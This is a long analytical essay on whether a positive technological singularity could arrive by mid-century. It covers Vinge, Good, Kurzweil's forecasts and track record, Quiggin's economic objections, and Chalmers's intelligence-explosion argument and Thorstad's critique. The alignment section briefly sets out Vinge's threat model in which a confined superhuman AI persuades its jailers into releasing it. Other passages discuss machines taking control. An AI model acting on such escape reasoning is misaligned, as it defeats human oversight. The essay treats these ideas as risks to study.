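# A positive technological singularity by mid-century: the arguments, the scenarios and the conditions for a good outcome

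## What a positive singularity by mid-century would be

A technological singularity is a period in which machines smarter than people drive change too fast for people to predict or follow. It has not happened, and researchers disagree about whether it will. In a positive singularity, people would survive, be better off by their own standards, and still be able to shape their future. The most commonly proposed cause is superhuman AI, often called superintelligence, which would outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Another possible cause is the upload, a computer model that behaves like a particular person's brain because it reproduces the brain's inner workings. Which arrives first matters because an upload would start with a person's memories and motives, while an AI would have whatever motives its makers managed to give it.

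### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not go on. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and the passage does not mention thinking machines.

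Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of machines overtaking people to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human powers quickly and at some stage to take control. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned this idea into an argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

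Good's claim depends mostly on that proviso, which is often left out. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, for example, ends the quotation just before it. Good was hopeful, and he opened by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. He was wrong to think it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up much better, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

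Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name and a date. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He based the date mainly on the steady growth of computer power. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

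Vinge thought that extending human intelligence with computers and networks, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the essay he had mostly given up that hope. One of his readers had objected that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and human instincts were shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

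### Three meanings of one word

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and sorted most of the discussion into three groups: accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, had already described roughly the same three groups as rival schools. People often treat the three as one idea, though different evidence bears on each.

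Accelerating change is the claim that technology helps people make more technology, so change is faster today than it was five hundred years ago and will be faster again tomorrow. Tests against historical data have given mixed results. Several researchers fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and the fit was good until about 1970, when population departed from the curve. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarises, found that a few long eras of steady growth, with abrupt jumps in between, fit the world economy well. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. On that reading, growth does not speed up smoothly, although another jump could come.

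If people cannot work out what a much smarter mind would do, they cannot foresee a world that such minds run. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". If this were strictly true, nobody could judge in advance whether a singularity would be positive, but Vinge did not hold the claim that strictly. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) conceded that nobody had learned anything more about the world after the singularity, but he thought the run-up to it was a more tractable question. The run-up is a reasonable thing to work on because people can still influence it.

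An intelligence explosion, the mechanism Good described, is a runaway sequence in which each AI system builds a more capable successor. Sandberg doubts that long-run historical data can support or refute it. A curve fitted to data from the farming era is little help in predicting what happens when software starts to do AI research, so the evidence has to come from AI research itself.

An event can be a singularity in one sense of the word but not in another. Sandberg describes a case, which he credits to Yudkowsky, where machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. Observers barely notice the rise while the machines are far below human level, but it looks like an explosion when the machines cross the narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one. The reverse can also happen. Vinge thought that rapid progress without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of technical riches that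 society never properly absorbs, and he would not have called it a singularity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, meant only a place where the old regularities stop holding. Nothing has to become infinite, as the mathematical sense of the word might suggest.

### What "positive" requires

Human survival is necessary for a positive singularity, but not sufficient. Vinge thought other outcomes could be more frightening than extinction. He also imagined minds of roughly human ability kept as components inside larger systems. Some would be very like people, but so single-mindedly devoted to their task that they would be considered mad today.

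Beyond survival, a positive singularity has to benefit people broadly, and those people have to judge the benefit for themselves. The outcome would not be positive if a few owners of machines lived splendidly while everyone else scraped by, or if a benevolent system gave people what it had decided was good for them.

The remaining condition is that people can still notice when something has gone wrong and change it, including arrangements they were happy with at first. Survival and prosperity don't guarantee this, as Vinge's own best case shows. He imagined that humans would become their own successors, lifespans would have no fixed end, and those who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". The unaltered people would live comfortably, but they would only appear to be in control and would depend on somebody else's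 goodwill.

Those who do alter themselves raise a harder problem. Vinge argued that a mind of fixed size cannot live indefinitely without starting to repeat itself, so it has to grow, and after enough growth it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. It is then unclear whether "better off by their own lights" refers to the standards of the person who chose or those of the being that resulted. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the ordinary frame of good and evil. He may be right about the later stages, but people alive at the start can still apply their own standards to the choices in front of them, which is all the three conditions require.

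An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. Alignment is the nearest modern equivalent of Good's docility, and Vinge gave two reasons to think it would be hard to achieve. First, he thought physical confinement would fail. If you were locked in your house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, he argued, over some years of your own time you would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set you free. Second, strict rules built into the machine might hold, but he expected them to make it less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the rival. This second argument assumes that safety reduces capability, and it is much weaker if an AI can share its users' goals without losing any ability.

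Even perfect alignment would not be enough to make a singularity positive. A system that does what its developers intend gives them enormous power, so the objection about a sinister elite applies to them as much as to people with amplified brains.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

Takeoff is the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff takes days to months, and a soft one takes years to decades. Vinge described a more extreme hard takeoff, lasting perhaps less than 100 hours and coming with no obvious warning. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he supported this by pointing out that malicious software can already spread very rapidly and that early humans could change their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. These analogies make a hard takeoff conceivable but don't indicate how probable it is.

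Vinge found many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff and very few in a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. Slow change gives people time to see and correct mistakes, though that time helps only if they are able to use it. Intelligence amplification might also let researchers keep up as events speed up.

Hanson's economic model of machine intelligence, again in Sandberg's summary, shows how a gradual change could go badly even if no machine disobeys anyone. At first computers complement human workers, which tends to raise the demand for skilled labour. As AI gets cheaper, machines start to replace workers, and human wages fall along with the price of computers. The economy doubles in months instead of years, but the transition takes a few years, slow enough to count as soft. The population of machine minds grows until resources run short. Whether humans end up richer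 on average depends on whether they keep a constant share of the capital, and the average would hide what happens to people who owned none to begin with. Brain emulations would have a similar effect, because copying skilled minds lowers what each can earn. The result depends on the assumption that machines mostly replace people, and a government could redistribute the gains, so the model is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

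Competition could also keep societies from using the extra time well. Vinge argued that each step in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures somebody else takes the step first. If so, a society could have twenty years' warning of a soft takeoff and still do very little about it.

Vinge once gave a reason why a fast takeoff may be less terrible than it sounds. At a 2007 seminar, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007), the host asked him how long AI would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them around. "About four hours," he said. If there is such a period, a faster takeoff would shorten it. His answer was a quip in a question session, and it assumes that wisdom arrives along with capability, which is far from obvious.

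A stronger reason is that a powerful system's behavior depends on its goals, which its developers may have settled before the takeoff begins. A well-aligned AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a week and leave people safe and still in charge, while a badly aligned one could take thirty years and leave them with nothing. But a hard takeoff removes the chance to repair an error, so a good outcome depends on the developers having got alignment right the first time. I think a slow takeoff is therefore usually safer, though it could still end badly.

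### The time window and the state of AI in 2026

Mid-century means 2050, and fifty years from now is 2076. Published forecasts fall on both sides of those dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, just before mid-century. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, well after 2076. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, though their definitions vary. The survey's 2047 date was thirteen years earlier than the one researchers had given the year before. An estimate that moves that far in one year is a weak guide to any particular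 decade, although the methods agree on the direction.

In December 2026 AI systems can work alone on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in parts of mathematics they have surpassed the best human results. Early in the year three language models drafted most of the RAND review, while staff directed, checked and revised the work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that on 9 June the AI company Anthropic gave the public access to a class of model it had at first judged too dangerous to release. Anthropic described the model, Claude Fable 5, as the state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested, and particularly strong in software engineering and scientific research. Newer models have since overtaken it. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 for a time before restoring it, which shows that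 developers can still withdraw a leading system.

The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in 2023, when no AI outperformed the best people at nearly all intellectual work. None does in December 2026 either, since the best systems still fail at a good deal of ordinary professional work. His wider window, which he reaffirmed in 2010, runs until 2030 and now looks far less eccentric than it did when he proposed it.

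In 2007 Vinge had also listed the signs to expect if the singularity was not coming: human engineers would still write software, larger and larger automation projects would fail, and demand for better hardware would disappear. These signs do not fit 2026 well, when AI writes a great deal of software and companies compete for the chips to run it. He was less accurate about how the singularity would come about, because machines have advanced much faster than any direct enhancement of the brain, although he would probably have counted a scientist working with an AI assistant as a case of amplified intelligence.

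## Kurzweil's forecast of a merger with machines in 2045

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on early systems for reading print and recognising speech, is far more optimistic about the singularity than Vinge was. He forecasts that AI will match people at everything by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have linked their brains to computers and become vastly more intelligent. This is the best-known forecast of a positive singularity by mid-century, and it is easier to examine than most because Kurzweil published his arithmetic and has made dated predictions since the 1980s.

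### From cheaper computing to 2045

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, added a second feedback to the idea of accelerating change. As computers become more useful, people spend more on them, which speeds up progress further. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade of this century brings twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, the second brings forty, and all ten together bring 20,460. This matches his much-quoted figure of about twenty thousand years for the century. But nobody has a unit for technological progress in general, so the figure is hard to test.

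Computing power per dollar is much easier to measure. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the speed $1,000 could buy, after inflation, doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of them. Other data show a similar trend. Between 1940 and 2014 the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year on average, halving roughly every eleven months. This step of the argument is sound, at least for the past.

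Kurzweil then estimated how much computation a human brain performs. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains, his round number for humanity, would perform 2 × 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of all humanity around 2049.

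The second amount is 10^10 times the first, or about 33 doublings. To fit 33 doublings into 26 years, computing per dollar has to double every nine and a half months on average, which is faster than in any period on his chart. He allowed for this with an equation in which the growth rate increases over time. If the doubling time stays at one year instead, the second date moves from 2049 to 2056. If it goes back to two years, the date becomes 2089, outside even a fifty-year window. An error in the estimate of the brain's computation affects the date much less. If a brain performs a hundred times more computation than Kurzweil thought, reaching the second amount takes between six and seven more doublings, or about five years at his pace.

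The year 2045 comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, he dated the singularity to the time when the computing capacity produced each year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Once $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. Kurzweil considered the early 2030s but rejected them because the change would not yet be profound enough. The 2045 date therefore depends on the threshold he chose, since the curve is smooth and has no break at that year.

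The threshold also covers only hardware, and Kurzweil accepts that hardware is not enough. In 2001 he preferred to get the software by scanning a human brain in detail and copying its design, eventually with robots the size of blood cells travelling through the capillaries. He also suggested training large neural networks to read and then giving them all the world's literature, which is fairly close to how companies build today's language models. Either way, he thought a machine that reached human level would necessarily go far beyond it, because computers are faster than neurons, forget nothing and can share what they learn. Anyone can download a trained speech recogniser in seconds, for example, whereas a person who learns French cannot copy the skill into a friend's head.

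### Why he expects it to go well

Kurzweil expects people to become part of superhuman AI, whereas most people who worry about it imagine something separate from us, with its own goals. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 we will multiply our intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created". Kurzweil wrote that the new intelligence would still represent human civilisation, because that civilisation already combines people and machines and the new minds would derive from biological designs. He expected the superhuman minds to be "transcendent servants" to people who chose not to merge, and to need only a trivial part of their capacity to look after those people.

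The merger would not guarantee a good outcome, partly because of its timing. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the merger in 2045, and he expects machines to pass human level once they reach it. For much of those sixteen years, superhuman AI would be separate from people or only loosely connected to them. Its developers would have to align it by some means other than the merger, and if they failed, people might never get the chance to merge.

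Even if the merger came in time, somebody would still have to solve the alignment problem. After a billionfold increase in intelligence, nearly all the thinking in a merged mind would take place in the machine part, and the person would remain in charge only if that part reliably pursued what the person wanted.

The biological origin of the new minds is only weakly reassuring. Human brains produce cruelty as well as kindness, and today's leading AI systems are not copies of brains. They do learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which supports Kurzweil's claim of continuity in a way he only partly foresaw, but a system can learn what people want without having the same goals.

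Kurzweil wrote that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion that they could switch the machines off. He was describing how things would look to people with unaided brains, and he expected the enhanced to keep up. But this splits humanity into two groups, and those who cannot or will not merge end up depending on the goodwill of the rest, as the unaltered people do in Vinge's best case. Kurzweil expects this goodwill mainly because it would require very little of the enhanced, but that only removes one motive for neglecting people and doesn't give anyone a motive to care for them.

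His argument would be stronger if the merger came early and gradually, so that human abilities rose along with those of machines. So far, mach
abilities have risen much faster.

### His record as a forecaster

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and people have since scored the first two sets. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he thought fair because he had made his predictions for decades, not single years.

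In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. The volunteers accepted predictions that had come true by 2011. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, made a separate, harsher assessment. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of an assessment of the 2019 predictions, in which 34 volunteers rated 105 statements.

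| Scored by | Predictions for | True or nearly so | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | about 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions. He had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he scored this as true because people carried music players in their pockets or pinned them to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. A reader in 1999 would probably have understood these predictions differently.

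The volunteers' percentages are also imprecise, because the volunteers disagreed about vague statements and some predictions were far easier than others. For 2019, they gave the highest marks to the prediction that a human underclass would still exist. There is also no base rate to compare the percentages with. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, given how specific many of the predictions were. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own record.

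The kinds of predictions Kurzweil got wrong matter more for 2045 than his overall score. He did badly on virtual reality, predicting that by 2019 phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected into the eye and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted in 2020 that carbon nanotube chips were not even close, while several software predictions, such as speech transcription and the wide use of neural networks, had recently come true. The commenter thought Kurzweil overestimates changes in hardware and biology and does much better on software. Human-level AI depends mostly on software, but linking brains to computers requires new hardware inside a living body, so his record supports the 2029 date better than the 2045 one.

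### The 2029 date in late 2026

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that we are now "in the singularity". Academics quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, arguing that AI cannot yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter. Their second point is already doubtful, since AI does part of the research that produces better AI. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus tried several definitions, including Kurzweil's merger through brain-computer interfaces, and found that none fits the present. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the AI industry, but he is plainly right that the merger has not happened.

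Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is usually that AI will be able to do everything any human can do. In mathematics, AI has already gone further than that. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to go the same way. Others in the debate reply that each further improvement in AI takes more resources than the last, and that AI still automates only short pieces of the research.

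Taken literally, "everything" includes plumbing, nursing and looking after a toddler, and AI seems unlikely to be able to do all of that within three years. If the forecast covers only intellectual work, it is early but quite possible. The central estimates from the prediction markets and computing-based models that RAND reviewed fall in the 2030s, so if these are right, Kurzweil would be wrong by only a few years. That would be a good result for a forecast made decades ahead, but it would be little evidence about whether brains and computers will merge sixteen years later.

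### Complexity and S-shaped curves

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* in 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would take a very long time. To keep to Kurzweil's timeline, they argued, progress in understanding "every facet of the human brain" would have to speed up enormously. They expected it to slow down instead because of what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons, so each advance makes the next one harder.

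AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides Allen and Greaves's argument according to three possible sources of the software for human-level AI: a scientific understanding of the brain, a working copy of a brain, or something equivalent that engineers build from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts replied that their evidence was too qualitative to show this. They could be right that progress was slow and much work remained, but wrong that the software was unlikely to arrive by 2045.

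Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. Even in that essay, Kurzweil gave an answer of sorts, writing that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has little to do with processing information, so engineers need not reproduce it. He also compared brain scanning with the sequencing of the human genome, which critics had expected to take thousands of years at the original speed and which finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. But that comparison is about collecting data, and Allen and Greaves were worried about understanding. Biologists had the genome's sequence long before they understood what most of it does.

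The objection has become weaker since 2011 where it concerns AI. Engineers have built systems that beat the best mathematicians without first working out how the brain does mathematics, so they did not need the neuroscience breakthroughs that Allen and Greaves thought essential. The objection still has force against the merger, because extending a person's thinking with a machine requires knowing a good deal about how that person's brain represents thoughts, and better chips don't provide that knowledge.

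Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, objects to the extrapolation. He thinks that what looks like exponential growth is the early part of an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that improvement in a particular technology tends to follow this shape, according to doc.surf's online encyclopedia article *technological singularity*, which also lists Modis among the sceptics.

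Past data cannot easily settle the dispute, because growth along an S-curve slows noticeably only when the ceiling is fairly near. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate is k(1 − x/L), where x is the present level, L the ceiling and k the starting rate. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still at 99% of its starting rate, and at 10% it is at 90%. A century of rapid growth in computing is therefore compatible with a ceiling far above today's level and with one that engineers will reach in twenty years.

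Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that as one technology nears its limit, engineers and investors have more reason to look for a replacement, so a new S-curve starts and the overall trend carries on. Computing had already made four such changes when he wrote. Kurzweil added in 2010 that physics limits computation, but that we would not reach that limit until late this century.

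This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the end of Moore's law must end progress in computing, but it is weaker support for the 2045 date. Four successful changes of technology make a fifth likely, but they don't show that it will come on time, and the forecast depends on the pace of progress increasing. Kurzweil expected the fifth change to be to three-dimensional circuits, with carbon nanotubes as his leading example, but nanotube circuits have not arrived. Even if the physical limits are distant, approaching them may be too expensive.

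Kurzweil also narrowed his law. In 2001 he applied it to all technology. By 2010 he applied it only to information technologies, and he gave men's razors as an example of something it does not cover. The narrower version fits the evidence better, but it leaves open how much of the economy will speed up along with computers.

### What cheap computing does to an economy

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) took up this question in *Singularity draft review*, when Kurzweil's book came out. He thought the appeal to Moore's law was the only part of the argument worth taking seriously, and he assumed for the sake of argument that computing would improve a thousandfold in twenty years. Computers could then do mostly what they already do, but very fast and almost for free, while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Or digital technology could take over one activity after another,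 as it had with photography and music, and each would then improve as fast as computing. In communications, Quiggin wrote, technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% once the signals became digital. A few years of such growth across the economy would not be Kurzweil's singularity, but it would make most economic forecasts useless.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is exactly 1, people buy twice as much when the price halves and spend the same. If it is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more. After ten halvings they spend 32 times as much, and computing is taking over the economy. If it is 0.5, spending after ten halvings is a thirty-second of what it was, and computing has become a cheap utility like tap water. Only a value very close to 1 keeps computing's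 share of the economy steady, which is why Quiggin called this a knife-edge. He estimated that the elasticity was slightly above 1.

Quiggin also suggested why demand might not grow explosively. In some problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires multiplying the amount of computation, so exponentially cheaper computing brings only steady progress. If much of intelligence works like this, a billionfold increase in computing would increase intelligence by far less than a billionfold.

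He ended the review unconvinced that the singularity was near but unwilling to rule out very rapid growth, and he thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republished the review in October, remarking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. That comparison is hard to defend after AI's progress over the past year. The price of AI output is falling fast and its use is growing fast, and Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, asked a stronger question in late November about whether use will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He thought it slightly more likely that AI will transform coding and mathematics and leave many other fields largely alone, though he added that no one can tell for sure.

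Kurzweil's general answer is that more and more fields are turning into information technologies. His main example in 2010 was medicine, which he said had progressed through lucky discoveries until biologists could read genes and test treatments on simulators. Sixteen years later, medicine still relies on human trials, which take as long as patients' bodies take to respond.

Quiggin qualifies his argument by writing that if superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will grow so fast that it takes over the economy. The demand he measured in 2005 was for machines that help people work, so it may be a poor guide to demand for machines that do the work themselves.

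## Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion and for uploading

Kurzweil's date depends on how fast computers get cheaper. In *The Singularity*, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers (2010) looked for an argument that doesn't depend on such a trend. He rewrote Good's reasoning as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode*, called Chalmers's essay the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. In the rest of the essay, Chalmers considers what would become of people and concludes that they should upload themselves, preferably gradually.

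### From human-level AI to AI far beyond it

Chalmers's argument has three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The second is that if there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The third is that if there is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, there will soon be AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to make other intelligent beings.

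Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws, so a good enough computer model of it would behave like a person. He measures intelligence by behaviour, so this model would count as human-level AI whether or not it was conscious. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our existence doesn't show that the job is easy, because creatures clever enough to ask the question will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it fails nearly everywhere else. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Companies have since made a lot of progress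 towards human-level AI by training neural networks, and this is now better evidence for the premise than either argument.

The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems. He notes that sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer. So if uploads came first, superhuman AI would still need another invention, although uploads running on fast computers might help to find it. Machine learning, the method behind today's AI, is extendible because engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer, as they have done for years.

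The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose the first AI above human level is 10% more intelligent than its creators. Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and calls this the proportionality thesis. The new AI can then design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. After n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1^n, which means a hundredfold increase within 49 generations. But if each gain is only half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting level. By 2012 Chalmers thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

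Some critics doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers answers that the argument works for any ability that helps its owner create systems with more of it, such as programming. Other abilities would grow too, but only as far as they depend on that one, as scientific ability plausibly does. Wisdom and happiness depend on it much less, though a brilliant designer could perhaps create wise or happy systems if it chose to. An explosion in programming ability could therefore happen without making anybody's life better.

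### What could stop the sequence

An intelligence explosion might not happen if people are already close to the highest possible intelligence, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit. People might also be just short of the ability to build anything cleverer than themselves. He considers diminishing returns a more serious obstacle than either. A nuclear war could also set technology back enormously, or the machines could run short of energy or money.

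He thought a lack of will was the most likely defeater. People could decide not to build such machines, governments could forbid them, or the machines could decline to build successors that might not serve their interests. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a foreign power might then get there first. Vinge had made a similar argument about bans. For the prospect of a positive singularity, this defeater differs from the others because a society that can decide to stop still controls its future.

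If returns do diminish, greater speed might make up for some of the loss. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined computers whose speed doubles after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, and even the early ones would keep to this schedule only if the designers could build each new generation of chips as fast as they could design it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that progress of this kind would probably stop accelerating once the generation time could get no shorter. Chalmers's argument needs only a large, finite increase in speed. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project,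 and he thinks such a being would be many levels beyond us. That seems right for work that consists entirely of thinking, but the Manhattan Project also required physical work, such as producing plutonium.

### From centuries to fifty years

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the other two. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. Even if his argument is sound, it therefore doesn't establish whether an intelligence explosion will happen by mid-century.

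A fifty-year conclusion requires human-level AI to arrive early. The evidence for this comes from forecasts and AI's recent record, with little from philosophy. The survey median of 2047 in the RAND review would leave 29 years until 2076, and a date in the mid-2030s would leave about forty. The later steps must also take years or about a decade, since two steps of several decades each would run past 2076. Chalmers thought "within years" was not unreasonable. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated a 60% chance that such an explosion, once AI had fully automated AI research, would compress more than three years of progress at the current rate into one. Finally, the argument requires that no defeater intervene, which is at least easier to hope for over fifty years than over several centuries.

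On the other hand, AI only somewhat better than the best people could still drive change too fast for people to follow, if it is fast and plentiful. A singularity therefore does not require machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. The less advanced AI arrives at the second of the three steps, before the proportionality thesis has to hold over dozens of generations of AI.

### Thorstad's objection

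David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the most thorough philosophical attack on the argument. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that AI would then improve at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered very little.

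In 2010 Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are right, and one example can't support even five generations of proportional gains, let alone 49.

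Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow down. Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research. Growth also runs into physical limits, and transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. The slowest part of a process can also hold back the rest. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.

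Thorstad's last reason is that performance has grown much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Researchers have applied exponentially more computing power to chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, but the results have improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which he thinks many readers will find implausible.

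How much of this counts against Chalmers depends partly on how fast the growth has to be. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he regards exponential growth as often too slow to count as an explosion. But twenty years is well within the decades that Chalmers allows, so the objection to his argument has to be that the doubling would not last.

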